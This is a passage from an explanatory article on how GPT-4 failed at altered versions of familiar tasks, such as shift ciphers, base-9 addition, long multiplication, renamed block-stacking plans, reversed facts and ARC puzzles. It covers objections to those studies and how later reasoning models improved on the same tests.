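Bayes' rule suggests why. Suppose the coded letters fit "owl" 50 times better than "own", but "own" is 10,000 times more probable after "of their". The odds then favour "own" by 200 to 1. A reliable decoder would give the coded letters so much weight that the probability of a word in English could never outweigh them. GPT-4 gave them less weight, so that probability could decide the answer.

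McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected GPT-4 to find difficult, so these scores do not measure how often it failed in everyday use. The experiments are stronger evidence about what caused its errors, because the researchers based their predictions on how GPT-4 was trained and confirmed them on several unrelated tasks. For example, GPT-4 put 97 percent of reversed word lists back in order when the result was an ordinary sentence, but only 53 percent when it was not.

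### Multiplication, planning and reversed facts

GPT-4 could do some long multiplication, but its accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported that it got 59 percent of products right for two three-digit numbers, but only about 4 percent for two four-digit numbers. McCoy and colleagues, using a different prompt, found 46 percent accuracy for three-digit numbers. When they wrote the numbers as words with alternating capitals, accuracy fell to 17 percent.

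In that format, GPT-4 once answered 226,960 for 285 × 796. The correct product is 226,860, so only a middle digit was wrong. Dziri and colleagues noticed the same pattern in general. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and rounding the numbers gives a good estimate of the first digits, but the middle digits require the whole calculation, with every carry correct. GPT-4 seemed to have learned these shortcuts better than the full multiplication procedure.

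Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time. It produced a working plan for about a third of 600 problems, while 39 of 50 people succeeded. The researchers then replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block, and explained what each action did. GPT-4's success rate fell below 5 percent, although the problems were logically identical. The new names would probably slow people down too, but the study tested people only with the ordinary names.

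Berglund and colleagues (2023) found a simpler failure, which they called the "reversal curse". GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Across about 1,000 celebrities, it named the parent 79 percent of the time when given the celebrity, and the celebrity 33 percent of the time when given the parent. The internet mentions Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so GPT-4 had mostly learned the fact in one direction. This is a failure of recall more than of reasoning, because a model can easily answer the reversed question when the original fact is in its prompt.

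### Objections to the tests

Better prompts often improved GPT-4's results. Fuller instructions raised its ConceptARC score to 33 percent. In Martínez's tests on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 70.9 percent with a bare request and 79.5 percent with tailored instructions and worked examples. Martínez estimated that this moved GPT-4 from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that part of the exam.

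Base-9 addition improved most. Two worked examples raised GPT-4's score from 39 to 67 percent, and 16 examples raised it to 88 percent. The examples did not change the model's parameters, so it must have been much more capable than its first score suggested. Wu and colleagues emphasised that a gap remained between base 9 and base 10, and that additional examples helped less and less. With 16 examples, GPT-4 still made more than 100 times as many mistakes in base 9 as in base 10 (11.6 percent against 0.1). Both interpretations are reasonable, since a system can have a skill and still be unable to use it reliably without help.

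Another objection is that researchers should have let GPT-4 use tools. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, add in any base or multiply large numbers, and GPT-4 could often write such programs. In July 2023, OpenAI gave paying users a version that could run its own code. Most people would also want pencil and paper for three-digit multiplication. Tests without tools still give evidence of what the model learned, but they underestimate what a person could do with it. Tools also help less with tasks that nobody knows how to write a program for, which included many ARC puzzles in 2023.

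Some defenders of GPT-4 thought the format of the questions was unfair. A token often contains several letters, so GPT-4 might have struggled with ciphers only because it did not receive the letters separately. But when McCoy and colleagues asked it to spell 1,000 single-token words, it got 99.9 percent right, which largely answers the objection for ciphers.

The complaint about ConceptARC was that people saw the puzzles as pictures, while GPT-4 received them as numbers. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave the 48 simplest puzzles as images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts them. It solved at most 25 percent, far fewer than the text-only GPT-4. But GPT-4V could not reliably describe the grids, so poor vision may have hidden its reasoning ability.

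The objection that the studies answered least well is that people make similar mistakes. Most people add more slowly in base 9, and readers often correct a misprint without noticing it. Wu and colleagues accepted that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure. They hypothesized that people would succeed with enough time to check their work, but had not tested this. The comparison with people is better supported for ConceptARC, because researchers gave people the puzzles and counted their mistakes.

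The altered tasks may also have been slightly harder in themselves. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. This seems unlikely to explain a fall from 98 to 39 percent, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

### What later models can do

The experiments showed that GPT-4's scores on familiar tasks overstated how widely it could apply the same skills. They could not show whether its successors would have the same weakness, because testing one model cannot establish whether a weakness is specific to that model or inherent in the method. Later results have partly answered that question.

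The largest change is on the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models generally solved at most 10 to 12 percent of the puzzles in the subsets they were tested on. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported about 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computation. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, July 2026).

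Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At first, language models without reasoning training scored close to zero on it, and reasoning models scored only a few percent. Less than a year later, Google reported a verified score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Size alone does not explain the improvement. GPT-4.5, despite its size, scored about 10 percent on ARC-AGI-1, far below o3-mini. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reported that three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also scored much higher on ConceptARC than three models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o. The training method therefore seems to have mattered most, although developers disclose too little about their models to rule out other differences. OpenAI had also trained the early version of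 o3 on many published ARC puzzles, so practice probably explains part of its score.

A model may also reach a correct answer by different reasoning than a person would. In the ConceptARC study, models had to state the rule they had used, and researchers compared these rules with those that people had given. When the models received the grids as text, the best ones were about as accurate as people, but their rules more often relied on accidental features of the examples instead of the intended concept. Their accuracy also fell sharply when they received the puzzles as images. The best models therefore mostly no longer fail these puzzles as GPT-4 did, but some of the doubt about what models have learned remains.

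OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4 at decoding ciphers, but it still did worse when the decoded sentence was improbable. In a 2024 follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression*, an early version of o1 decoded 92 percent of the most probable sentences and 47 percent of the least probable, compared with 51 and 13 percent for GPT-4. The gap between the two rates grew from 38 to 45 percentage points, but the ratio fell from about 4 to 2. This fits the original paper's explanation that the weakness comes from training on next-word prediction, since OpenAI had added a new kind of training without replacing it.

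Planning improved in a similar way. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that the early version of o1 solved 98 percent of the ordinary block problems and 53 percent of those with disguised names. A conventional planning program solves all problems of both kinds at much lower cost. Letting a language model call such a program is still a sensible choice for anyone who needs a reliable plan.

A model's accuracy at multiplication depends on both its training and its tools. In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, whereas GPT-4o struggled beyond four. Writing out the steps lets a model calculate the middle digits rather than predict them directly, though it will still make errors if the multiplication is long enough. A model that can run code avoids these errors.

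Reasoning helps less with the reversal curse, because a model cannot work out by reasoning a name it fails to recall, though it can sometimes list likely candidates and check each one in the direction it knows. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem in smaller models by also training them on text in reverse order, which changes the training data rather than the model's size. In everyday use, giving the model a search engine is usually enough, since it can reverse the fact once it finds a page that mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer and her son.
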